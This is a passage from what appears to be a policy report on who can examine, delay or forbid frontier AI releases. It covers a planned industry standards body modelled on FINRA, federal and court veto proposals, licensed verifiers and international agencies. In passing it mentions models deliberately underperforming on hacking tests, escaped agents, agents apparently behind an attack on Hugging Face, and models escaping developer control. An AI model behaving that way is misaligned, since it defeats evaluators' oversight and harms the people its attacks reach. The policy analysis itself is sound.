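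After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, Washington announced in September that the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are, would also set up their own channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue. Reuters reported that China had agreed to the talks. The channel could help one government warn the other about escaped agents, but it would give neither a say in the other's releases.

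The table shows what each arrangement allowed on 4 December 2026. "By consent" means that the developer can refuse.

| Arrangement | Examine a model | Delay a release | Forbid a release | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | By consent | No | No | United States, five developers |
| June order and August framework | By consent | By consent, up to 30 days | No | United States, apparently closed models only |
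| US export controls | As part of a licence review | Yes, until a licence is granted | Yes, for access by foreign nationals | Worldwide, for technology under US export rules |
| White House Accord | By an auditor the company chooses | No | No | Six companies |
| Britain's AISI | By consent | No | No | Britain |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes, by restricting availability | Yes, mainly by withdrawal or recall | EU market |
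| Australia's plan | Independent evaluation, once there is a law | Not announced | Not announced | Australia |
| Paris call | Some independent testing, by consent | No | No | Signatories |
| California and New York laws | No, but the states receive incident reports | No | No | Large developers covered by each state's law |
| Illinois law | Compliance audits from 2028 | No | No | Large developers covered by the state's law |
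| US-China channel | No | No | No | The two governments |

### Whether overlapping authorities are enough

One could conclude from this list that AI does not need a single body. A California developer that wants to sell a closed model worldwide may show it to CAISI, AISI and the NSA before release. State law requires it to publish a framework, and it must satisfy the Commission if it wants European customers. One authority's mistake need not be final, and the largest companies have no single body to capture.

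The benefit of having several authorities test a model depends on whether they miss the same dangers. Suppose three authorities test every model and each has a 60% chance of noticing a serious danger. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%. If they all miss the same dangers, the chance is 40%, the same as with one authority. Their mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because they depend on the developer for access, they use similar methods, and a model that deliberately does badly on one hacking test may do so on all of them.

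An authority that notices a danger may also lack the power to stop the release. If only one of the three authorities can forbid a release and the others do not share what they found, a dangerous model gets through 40% of the time, even if their mistakes are independent. Sharing would help a great deal, but the authority with the power would still have to accept the others' tests as grounds for using it.

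The strictest large market can set the rule for everyone, because developers like to sell one product everywhere. A model that Europe would recall may therefore never appear in that form, though a company can also release it elsewhere and leave Europe until later. In the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic switched the models off for all its customers in response to one country's order. The suspension had worldwide effect because Anthropic was an American company running the models on its own service.

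Existing authorities could do little about Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3, even if Anthropic is right that it poses a major risk of cyberattacks. The August framework apparently does not cover open weights, Z.ai did not sign the Accord, and American export controls do not apply to a model published from China. The Commission is more or less the only authority that could act against Z.ai, and only in the European market after the release. People elsewhere could go on downloading and copying the model.

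A closed American model can face the opposite problem, because the authorities may judge it on unrelated grounds and reach different verdicts. For example, a model might be poor at hacking but give some help with dangerous viruses. CAISI might be worried, but the NSA would not designate the model, because the June order's benchmark measures only hacking. The Commission might accept the developer's argument that the risk is within the limits of its own framework. The Commerce Secretary might or might not send a letter. The developer would have followed every procedure and still be unable to predict whether it would be allowed to keep selling the model.

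A common rule would make release decisions more predictable, but it could also be wrong everywhere at once. If governments had agreed in 2023 on a limit based on computing power, they might have spent the following years enforcing a poor measure. This risk is a good reason to keep several examiners with different methods, but a much weaker reason to have several secret or undefined pass marks, since nobody can compare results when the criteria are unpublished.

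The Trump administration has come closest to acting as a convener, at least for American companies. It brought the leading developers to the White House in August and September, and it can follow up with penalties. But it suspended one company's models without publishing a standard, and it apparently left open-weight developers out of its framework. Chinese developers also have no reason to accept it as neutral. The Commission has clearer powers and consulted far more people, but it could not get Meta to sign the Code. France and its partners invited everyone to Paris but had no power to make them attend.

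## The standards body that the leading companies are planning

On 15 September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Google and Anthropic to create a standards body for advanced AI. The three companies already belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an association that publishes safety guidance but does not judge releases. For the new body, they looked to how the United States regulates stockbrokers.

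### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, a few days after they made their first safety promises at the White House. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, lists the Forum's three tasks as identifying best practices and standards, advancing safety research, and helping companies, governments, universities and civil society share information.

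The Forum has published briefs and technical reports on subjects such as what a safety framework should contain and how to test a model for dangerous knowledge of biology. It also helped set up a fund for outside safety research. In 2025 its members agreed to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

This work helps companies describe their policies in similar terms, but each member still chooses its own thresholds. When Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with filters, neither company needed the Forum's permission.

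The Forum would struggle to start giving permission. Its members fund and govern it, so a member's competitors would help decide any verdict on that member's model. It has no inspectors who can demand evidence, and a member that disliked a verdict could resign.

### How FINRA works

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit organisation that regulates American brokerage firms. It is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning the industry pays for it and helps run it. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises most of its work, so the term "self-regulatory" is slightly misleading.

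A firm that buys and sells shares for the public generally has to join FINRA before it can do business. Members pay fees based on factors such as revenue, staff size and trading volume, so a large bank pays far more than a small broker. FINRA's board must have more members from outside the industry than from inside it. The board usually has to submit new rules to the SEC, which asks the public for comments and then approves or rejects them. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules itself.

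Suppose a broker keeps moving a retired customer's savings from one fund to another to earn commissions. FINRA's examiners inspect every member firm regularly, and risky firms more often, so they may notice the pattern in her firm's records. They can demand documents and testimony, and FINRA can bar a broker from the industry just for refusing. If the evidence is good enough, FINRA's enforcement staff bring a complaint before a panel, usually a FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry. The panel can fine, suspend or bar the broker. She can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

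FINRA's predecessor began with much less power. The Maloney Act of 1938 let brokers' associations register with the SEC, and the predecessor was founded in 1939. Firms could stay out, but the law allowed members to give each other trade discounts and refuse them to outsiders, so staying out was expensive. Congress made membership compulsory in 1983.

Compulsory membership makes government supervision more important. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities before the SEC could review the decision. The court thought Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that a private body cannot put a firm out of business without such a review.

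Unlike a body that judges AI releases, FINRA mainly regulates firms and people rather than products. It does not test a share before brokers sell it. The closest it comes is reviewing many public share offerings before they go ahead, when it checks the fees and terms of the underwriters, the firms that sell the new shares. This review assesses whether the underwriters charge too much, not whether the company is a good investment.

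### Hassabis's proposal

On 14 July 2026, Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI counterpart to FINRA in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. His company's models would be among the first to be tested. He wants the United States to go first, with either a public-private partnership under federal oversight or a self-regulatory organisation, and hopes that other countries will later agree on shared standards.

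The body would choose benchmarks and set a threshold for each. A model that met the thresholds would be called "Frontier-class", and its developer would be called a "Frontier Lab", regardless of which country it was in or whether its models were open or closed. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups or universities, would be exempt. The body would update the benchmarks as models improved.

Which models the body covers would depend on where it set the threshold. Suppose it had used the Artificial Analysis index in September 2026, when Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 and the best Chinese open models scored around 45. A threshold of 50 would have exempted all the Chinese open models, including GLM-5.3, which Anthropic considers a major hacking risk. A threshold of 40 would have included them.

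If the threshold rises with the best models, a model that needed a review one year might also be exempt the next, although it would be just as useful to someone making a virus. For dangers like that, a fixed threshold seems better, even if it covers more developers each year.

Hassabis expects the label "Frontier Lab" to carry prestige. If he is right, developers will probably have less reason to score badly on purpose to avoid a review, as long as the review is voluntary. Prestige may not be enough once a bad result in the review can keep a model off the market.

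At first, Frontier Labs would voluntarily share each model up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories, which are government research centres, on tests relevant to national security. It would test models for hacking, biological threats and other serious dangers, as well as for deception and attempts to get around safeguards. It would also check practices such as watermarking AI-generated images and keeping a model's reasoning in text that people can read. After release, developers would work with the body on any critical vulnerabilities that were found.

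The tests would change often, perhaps every quarter at first. Developers would help write the early ones, but Hassabis wants the body to learn to write its own and keep them secret, so that developers cannot tune their models to pass. This would address one weakness of tests that each company designs for itself, and it would also make the body's staff hard to replace.

If six developers each released four frontier models a year, the body would conduct 24 reviews of 30 days each and have about two models in review at any time. CAISI and its predecessor completed more than 40 assessments in about two and a half years, so an organisation with more money could manage that number of reviews, but it would have difficulty finishing each one in 30 days.

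Hassabis expects most of the money to come from industry, because the body would need excellent researchers and enough computing power for large tests. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. He doesn't specify how many seats they would have or who would appoint them.

The voluntary stage would end once the tests had proved effective and robust. "Formalisation could quickly follow", and a frontier model would then have to pass the tests before its developer could deploy it in the United States. No earlier effort by the companies had set a pass mark with real consequences. This is also the least developed part of the proposal. Hassabis does not explain who would judge whether the tests were good enough, or how high the pass mark would be.

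It makes sense to try out a test before making it compulsory, but the developers would help write the first tests and supply the models used to check whether they worked, so they would have a lot of influence over when the voluntary stage ended. For stockbrokers, that stage lasted 44 years. A private body also can't bar companies from a market by itself, so Congress would probably have to pass a law to make the tests compulsory.

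If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs. This would affect training as well as release. FINRA has no comparable power to make its whole industry do less business. The body would need government backing for a slowdown more than for any of its other powers, because competitors that arranged one among themselves could violate antitrust law.

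### How the plan lost its government supervisor

*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations on 23 July, suggested that the industry and the administration could soon converge on a regulator like FINRA. OpenAI's statement in September seemed consistent with that suggestion. According to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), the statement traced the companies' idea to Hassabis's proposal.

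On 24 September The Information reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight. They had provisionally named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. OpenAI had confirmed the joint work on the record, but the body's name, timetable, functions and candidates for top jobs come from unnamed people. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that The Next Web had not independently verified the report.

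The companies had first wanted a body with federal oversight, but the White House's draft order for one stalled. Stan attributes this to a lack of support inside the administration. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, instead attributes it to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia. Both explanations could be true, since opposition from two such powerful companies may have led the draft's supporters to abandon it.

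According to the same unnamed sources, the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government got further involved. The companies would have to design the body themselves and hope that a government later accepted it. For stockbrokers, Congress had instead first decided what an association had to look like and who would supervise it, and the association then registered on those terms.

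### What the authority would do

The authority would reportedly have four main jobs. It would support testing by outsiders before a model's release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices, and set qualifications for outside auditors.

Making promises specific could be quite useful. A developer that has promised outside testing before release can now keep its word by giving one evaluator a few days with a heavily filtered model. A standard could require, for example, three weeks' access and a version without filters. An auditor could then check whether the developer had kept its promise, and customers could compare developers that had made the same promise.

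A standard for incident reporting would also need to specify when the deadline starts. Suppose developers had 72 hours to report an incident. OpenAI took nine days to realise that its agents were probably behind the attack on Hugging Face. If the 72 hours had started with the attack, OpenAI would have missed the deadline before it knew there was anything to report. If they had started when OpenAI realised this, its report could have come a week after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. A better rule might also require developers to monitor their agents closely enough to notice when they cause an incident.

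The plan for auditors may already be late. Under the White House Accord, the authority's three founders are to hire external auditors by the end of December 2026, so they will probably have to choose them before the authority has decided what an auditor should know or how independent it should be.

The working group had not settled whether the authority would test models itself. CAISI already does some testing, but 李 reports that some members doubted it had enough resources for increasingly complex tests. They wanted to supplement CAISI's tests. Nobody had decided how the two organisations would divide the work.

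If the authority ran its own tests, it could pay for the researchers and computing power that CAISI lacks. But it would then write the standard and test its founders' models against it, presumably with the founders' money. If it left testing to others, it would depend on CAISI, whose agreements with developers are voluntary, and on auditors that the developers hire. Two testers could also disagree, and a developer would advertise the better result unless the standard specified in advance which one counted.

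None of the authority's reported duties includes deciding whether a particular model is ready for release. The authority might specify how to test a model and who is qualified to check the work, but leave the release decision to the developer. According to Stan, the plan's enforcement powers had not been set out.

OpenAI supports an effort separate from the authority, called Appia, which OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes as turning international standards into practical criteria that third parties can check. The two projects could help each other if Appia wrote the criteria and the authority certified the people who apply them, but they could also produce two sets of criteria for the same audit.

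### Candidates and status in December

The working group was discussing a chief executive, a chair and a scientific adviser. It had reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming chief executive, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial website. Krishnan was a partner at the venture capital firm a16z before advising the White House on AI policy from January 2025 to June 2026.

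Other people reportedly under discussion for the top posts were Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden; Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; and the investor David Friedberg. The possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, and Paul Christiano. The unnamed sources said that the group had not formally approached some of these people and some might no longer be under consideration.

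The list suggests that the companies want a body that both American parties would take seriously. But both possible scientific advisers have ties to the companies that would found the body. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI, and METR evaluates the companies' models. Either would bring a great deal of knowledge but would need clear rules on recusal.

The companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. A news aggregator said in October that the authority had launched, but as of 4 December 2026 none of the three companies appears to have announced a launch or named a chief executive.

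In late November the founders had still not agreed on shared rules. Sam Altman wrote that he hoped developers could "agree as a field to common limits", according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*. A week later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asked for legislation. Anthropic had meanwhile begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, without waiting for a new standards body.

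The plan may still go ahead on schedule in early 2027, but the reasons for leaving the government out have weakened. The Business Times reported that Democratic victories in the November midterm elections and growing public concern had made safety legislation more likely. A new law could give the authority the official status it lacks, or assign its work to someone else.

### How far it resembles FINRA

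The table compares FINRA with Hassabis's proposal of July 2026 and with the plan for the authority as unnamed sources described it in September.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Reported plan for the authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's part | The SEC supervises it | Federal oversight, and work with agencies on tests | None |
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokerage firms | Voluntary review at first, later compulsory for the US market | Undecided |
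| Money | Members' fees | Mostly from industry | Not reported |
| Board | More outsiders than industry members | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Not reported |
| Approval of rules | Usually the SEC, after public comment | Not stated | No outside approval reported |
| How it checks | Regular examinations, with power to demand documents | Tests up to 30 days before release | Support for outside tests, and qualified auditors. Its own testing is undecided |
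| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Later, no deployment in the United States without a pass | Not reported |
| Appeals | Within FINRA, then to the SEC and the courts | Not stated | Not reported |
| Cost of leaving | The firm generally has to stop doing business with the public | None at first. Later, its models would still need to pass | None reported |

"Not reported" may only mean that the working group had not reached the subject or nobody had told a reporter about it. Still, the plan described in September looks more like the Frontier Model Forum with auditors than like FINRA. FINRA is effective mostly because the law requires firms to join and gives people who lose a case somewhere to appeal.

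FINRA's voluntary predecessor is a fairer comparison, since a new body can't be expected to have all of FINRA's powers in its first year. But the government supervised even that association, which could legally disadvantage firms that didn't join.

### Objections and replies

Critics' most common objection is that the companies would be writing their own rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. According to Stan, Bill Gates has said that self-regulation is not enough for AI.

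The companies can reply that they employ many of the people who know how to test a frontier model, and that the White House asked them to go first. These are good reasons to let them help write the tests, but weaker reasons to let them choose the pass mark, where their interests differ most from the public's.

Independent board members would help only if they had enough votes. Suppose the authority had nine board members, three from the founding companies and six from outside, and needed six votes to adopt a standard. The companies could then block a standard with the help of one outsider. The SEC can impose a rule on FINRA that FINRA's board doesn't want, but nobody would have that power over the authority.

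Some people in the industry also feared that the authority would make it harder to enter the market, and that open developers in particular would have little say in the standards, according to 李. Hassabis's answer is to exempt models below the frontier and give open-source developers a place on the board. The exemption would protect most small companies, but not one that built a frontier model.

Basing fees on revenue could remove much of the cost burden on small developers. Suppose a review costs $5 million. That is 0.01% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $50 billion, but 5% for one that earns $100 million. If each paid 0.01% of its revenue instead, the small developer would owe $10,000. FINRA's fees also depend partly on revenue, and it reserves some board seats for small firms.

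Whatever fees it charged, the authority would still have to decide what to test. Testing a model with its filters on would understate the danger of open models, because users can remove the filters. A test without them would measure what an attacker could get from an open model, but it would overstate the danger of many closed models in use. The authority would therefore need to test each model in the form that attackers could get, and open models would probably fail more often. Whether that is unfair depends on one's position in the dispute over open weights.

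Meta and many developers of open models, which include some of the founders' main competitors, were also not expected to be in the first round of assessments. The sources said the standards might apply to them later, if their models became capable enough. But a private body can't apply a standard to a company that hasn't agreed to it, so Meta would have to accept an invitation or be required by law to comply.

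Meta may be easier to persuade than it was in the summer. It signed the White House Accord in September, and in November Alexandr Wang, who leads its work on AI, called for urgent progress on safety. Asianet Newsable reported that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improved itself without constraint. His remarks don't commit Meta to joining the standards body, though, and Meta's chief executive had opposed the public version of the same plan.

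Chinese developers have less reason to join a body that three American competitors founded. Starting with those three companies still seems reasonable, because a small group can agree sooner and a working standard for three companies would be better than waiting for everyone. But the standard would be less effective at making developers hold models back, because customers could switch to Chinese open models. Under Hassabis's compulsory stage, a Chinese developer would need a passing result to offer its model in the United States. American cloud companies might have to stop hosting models that failed, but people could still download the weights from elsewhere.

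Even the founders could leave, and no penalty for doing so has been reported. Membership might still become valuable enough that no company would want to lose it. If banks, hospitals and insurers insisted on models from certified developers, a company that left would lose customers. The stockbrokers' discounts worked in much the same way, but a law specifically allowed them. AI developers that agreed to treat outsiders worse would risk an antitrust suit.

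Certification would also have to be worth more to a developer than the delays cost it. Suppose a standard delayed a new model by 30 days, and the developer permanently lost $50 million in sales for each day of delay. Waiting would cost it $1.5 billion. If losing its certificate would cost it $500 million a year in sales, the developer would do better to leave and release the model at once, provided it could get certified again within three years. These figures are invented, but the authority could face this problem the first time it asked a founding company to wait.

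## Other designs for a body that could decide

A founding company could leave the planned standards authority if it disliked a verdict, but it could not opt out of regulation by a federal agency. After the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend two models in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) observed that Washington could now stop a model but had not settled who should make that decision or on what evidence. Some proposals from politicians, companies and researchers would give the decision to officials or judges, while others would leave it with the developer and make the developer's reasons public.

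### A federal agency with power to block a release

In June 2026 Amodei proposed, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, regulating frontier models in a similar way to airliners. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner design before airlines can carry passengers in it. Amodei had previously supported laws that required only disclosure, because rules written before the dangers were clear might have created pointless work and missed the real risks. By June he thought the dangers were clear enough, largely because of what Claude Mythos Preview could do to computer security.

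He wanted compulsory testing for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government would be able to block or reverse a release. OpenAI had published its own plan eight days earlier, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in that plan could not block anything.

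Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published with the essay, describes the procedure. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Each developer would hire an independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would get the unredacted risk report, access to the most capable models and reasonable answers to its questions, and would publish a review that includes any disagreements with the developer. Officials at a government agency would read all this and decide whether to act.

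Anthropic offers several ways to limit the agency's power. In one, the agency would need more than its own opinion of a model to act. It would have to show that the developer had not published the required reports, that the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access, or that the developer or evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could then seek fines, a ban on further releases until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

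This differs from the FAA's approach because the evaluator would review the company regularly, but the framework does not require a review before each release. A developer could therefore release a model between reviews without anyone's approval.

Anthropic later turned the framework into a draft bill, which Politico reported on 16 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk that it would kill or seriously injure over 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators would report any such danger within 72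 hours of finishing an assessment, and the department could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model.

A limit on damage is incomplete without a probability. A model with a 2% chance of causing $2 billion in damage has an expected cost of $40 million. A model that is certain to cause $900 million in damage has an expected cost more than 20 times as high, but only the first model could reach the limit.

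Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objects that the July attack on Hugging Face would not have met the draft bill's threshold either. He quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defending the draft. Cimino says the threshold comes from existing California law and that Anthropic is open to changing it. Cimino also wants courts to apply a meaningful standard because the power to halt a model could be abused. Mowshowitz replies that the government should stop a dangerous model first and argue about it in court afterwards, since some mistakes can't be undone. But he calls it a big improvement that a court could also halt a company's internal use of a model.

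Whether an official should have to ask a judge before stopping a release probably depends on the form of release. If a closed model is already on sale and the judge takes two weeks to rule, the public is exposed during that time, but the developer can then withdraw the model. Asking a judge first also protects companies from an official with a grudge. But if a developer is about to publish weights, a ruling two weeks later is useless.

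The draft would bar all other departments from suspending a model. This might not have prevented the June suspension, because the Commerce Department sent the letter to Anthropic, and Cimino says the draft leaves export controls in place.

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) described Anthropic's bill on 5 November as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reported that Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz had drafted another.

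An older bill, proposed in September 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, is closer to the FAA model. It would require developers of advanced AI to submit their systems to the Energy Department for testing and approval before deployment. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) reports that the department could demand the code, training data and weights, and that developers who deployed a system without complying would be fined $1 million a day. The policy analyst Dean Ball called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI".

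He is right that one slow office could hold up every developer. The fine is also weak against the companies that matter most. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue could ignore the department for a year and pay $365 million, or 0.7% of that revenue.

### Licensed private verifiers

Governments could instead license private organisations to judge developers and then supervise those organisations. California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. A developer sued over harm caused by a certified model could have used the certificate as a defence. Developers could still have released models without certification.

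AB 1405, another, more modest California bill from 2025, would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register helps a customer find out who audited a model, but it does not determine what the auditor should test or what result is good enough.

The most detailed plan of this kind is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license independent verification organisations (IVOs). Each applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan with its own proposed tests and methods. The Under Secretary would decide whether the tests were adequate, and Congress would not choose them.

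Only "very large" developers would have to hire an IVO. These are companies that, over the previous three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The IVO could see a developer's unredacted records at any time. It would judge whether the developer's safeguards kept the risk of catastrophe acceptable, which the bill defines as outweighed by the model's expected benefits. A catastrophe means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

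An IVO could not forbid a release. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that an IVO that found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model without asking a judge, for 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a full written one. Renewing the order would require a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day.

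No federal official could use any other power to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, so a letter like the one Anthropic received in June would need a different justification.

The bill does less about dangers that are serious but not imminent. Fathom (2026), the non-profit that developed the IVO model, welcomed the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses earlier.

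Fathom expects competition to improve the tests, because IVOs could refine their methods faster than Congress can amend a law. But developers choose their own IVO and may prefer a lenient one. Anthropic's framework calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases.

The FRONTIER Act relies more on the threat of losing a licence. An IVO would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make. The rule is clever because it gives the IVO a good reason to put the problems it finds in writing.

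It would work slowly, though, if the Under Secretary relied on catastrophes to reveal mistakes. Suppose a careless IVO approves models that together have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, while a careful one keeps the chance to 0.2%. The careless IVO still has about a 90% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe. The Under Secretary could also revoke an IVO's licence for using obsolete methods, but she would need staff who understood the methods as well as the IVO did.

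LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the bill, which went to two House committees on 23 July. The lead sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and that the bill might be part of a package ready for a House vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). If the bill has not become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

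The main dispute is over state laws. The bill would stop states from imposing new transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risks. It came from a larger draft, which Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety. But he thought the draft's limits on state laws would make it do more harm than good. CNA reports that he considers Anthropic's draft bill "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act.

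### A board that writes rules for auditors

Each IVO would use its own methods. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes one board to develop, and keep updating, the methods that all auditors use. Developers would take an active part, along with regulators, the public and people harmed by AI systems. The board would not audit models itself.

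Manheim and colleagues argue that publishing more fixed standards is harmful, because the standards contradict each other, companies ignore them and nobody has the job of withdrawing the old ones. Their example is ChatGPT, which in less than a year got a new underlying model and gained the ability to handle images. In early 2023, programmers also linked several copies of a language model into a program called AutoGPT, which carried out multi-step plans. No earlier audit had tested for this. A model can also become more dangerous without changing, for instance when somebody releases a better virus-design tool that people can use alongside it.

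A fixed numerical limit also gives developers a reason to stop just below it if reducing the risk further costs money. And test questions can leak into the data that developers use to train their next model.

The auditors would examine the model and also how the company collects data, whether its staff can report problems and whether it has a clear procedure for stopping training. Manheim and colleagues take this idea from industries such as nuclear power and medicines, where inspectors can't judge safety from the finished product alone.

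In their design, an audit establishes facts and does not approve or forbid anything. They compare it to a financial audit that finds a company has more debts than assets. The auditor has done the job properly, and others decide what to do. But they insist that the audit must report failures even when the developer has since repaired them. Otherwise a company can submit an unsafe model, rely on its auditors to find the faults, and fix only those they notice. They also want any confidentiality agreement between an auditor and a developer to be public, so that readers know what the auditor may be unable to say.

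The board would be useful only if others relied on its methods. Accounting has a comparable board, the Financial Accounting Standards Board. American public companies follow its rules because the SEC recognises them. Without similar recognition, an AI board would probably become one more publisher of guidance, which is the problem Manheim and colleagues complain about.

### An international agency

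The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft are American proposals, and neither could stop a Chinese company from publishing weights in China. An international agency might, if the Chinese government joined it. The literature review *International AI Institutions* sorts 49 proposals for new international bodies into seven models. Some of these bodies would only establish scientific facts, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. Others would coordinate national rules or enforce restrictions.

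Sam Altman prefers something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. The United States would lead a forum that certified countries and companies, and those that refused its standards could lose access to frontier models and markets.

The IAEA's member states govern it, and its inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It cannot punish a country that cheats, but it can report the country to the UN Security Council, whose permanent members can each veto a response. Countries without nuclear weapons accepted full inspections partly in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology, but the five states the non-proliferation treaty recognises as nuclear powers did not have to accept them. An AI agency that copied this bargain would be strictest with countries that have no frontier developers, even though most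 of the models worth inspecting would be in the United States and China.

Other countries could act without waiting for those two. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a commentary in which Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that middle powers such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the European Union make access to their combined markets depend on pre-deployment testing and independent audits. These countries could also share laboratories and a system for reporting incidents. LaForge and Orr want them to agree on an agenda before a summit in Geneva in June 2027. More than 30 political leaders have backed a call for an international AI agency.

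Acting together would give these countries much more influence. Suppose their standard would cost a developer $2 billion a year to meet, and the developer earns $1.5 billion a year in each of ten countries. It would do better to leave if only one country demanded the standard, but if all ten did, leaving would lose it $15 billion a year, so it would comply. Each country would have to accept the chance of losing the best models for a while, and a government whose companies were falling behind might be tempted to make an exception.

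Market access also matters much less to a developer that gives its weights away, since people in these countries could still download the model.

An agency might also be created before its members agree on the science. *International AI Institutions* raises the objection that scientists had spent almost two decades on international climate assessments before governments created the climate panel. This is a stronger argument against a global pass mark than against shared laboratories, which could help members reach agreement.

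### How three other fields got a recognised body

#### Recombinant DNA

In 1974 a group of leading biologists publicly asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew how dangerous the results might be. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the estimated danger, and that some experiments should wait.

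The meeting had no authority over anyone. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the approach into detailed guidelines and made compliance a condition of its grants, which most American university biologists needed. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without the required approval, and the NIH withdrew some of his funding. Compliance was voluntary for companies that took no NIH money, though many did comply.

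*International AI Institutions* cites a study that counts the Asilomar guidelines among the more successful nonbinding rules. They succeeded partly because the NIH could relax them as experiments proved safer than feared.

AI has had meetings that resemble Asilomar, including the Partnership on AI's dinner in 2019, but frontier developers do not depend on a public agency for grants. The closest counterpart is probably the government as a customer, which could refuse to buy models from developers that ignored a release standard. A company with tens of billions of dollars in private revenue might accept that loss, however. Stanford's proposed review board would have had power like the NIH's only over outside researchers, who needed the developers' models.

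#### Nuclear power

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 happened at one company's plant in Pennsylvania, but it threatened the whole American nuclear industry. By the end of the year the operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include engineers from other operators, regularly inspect each plant and grade it. The public does not see the grades, but the plant's chief executive has to discuss them with the heads of other companies.

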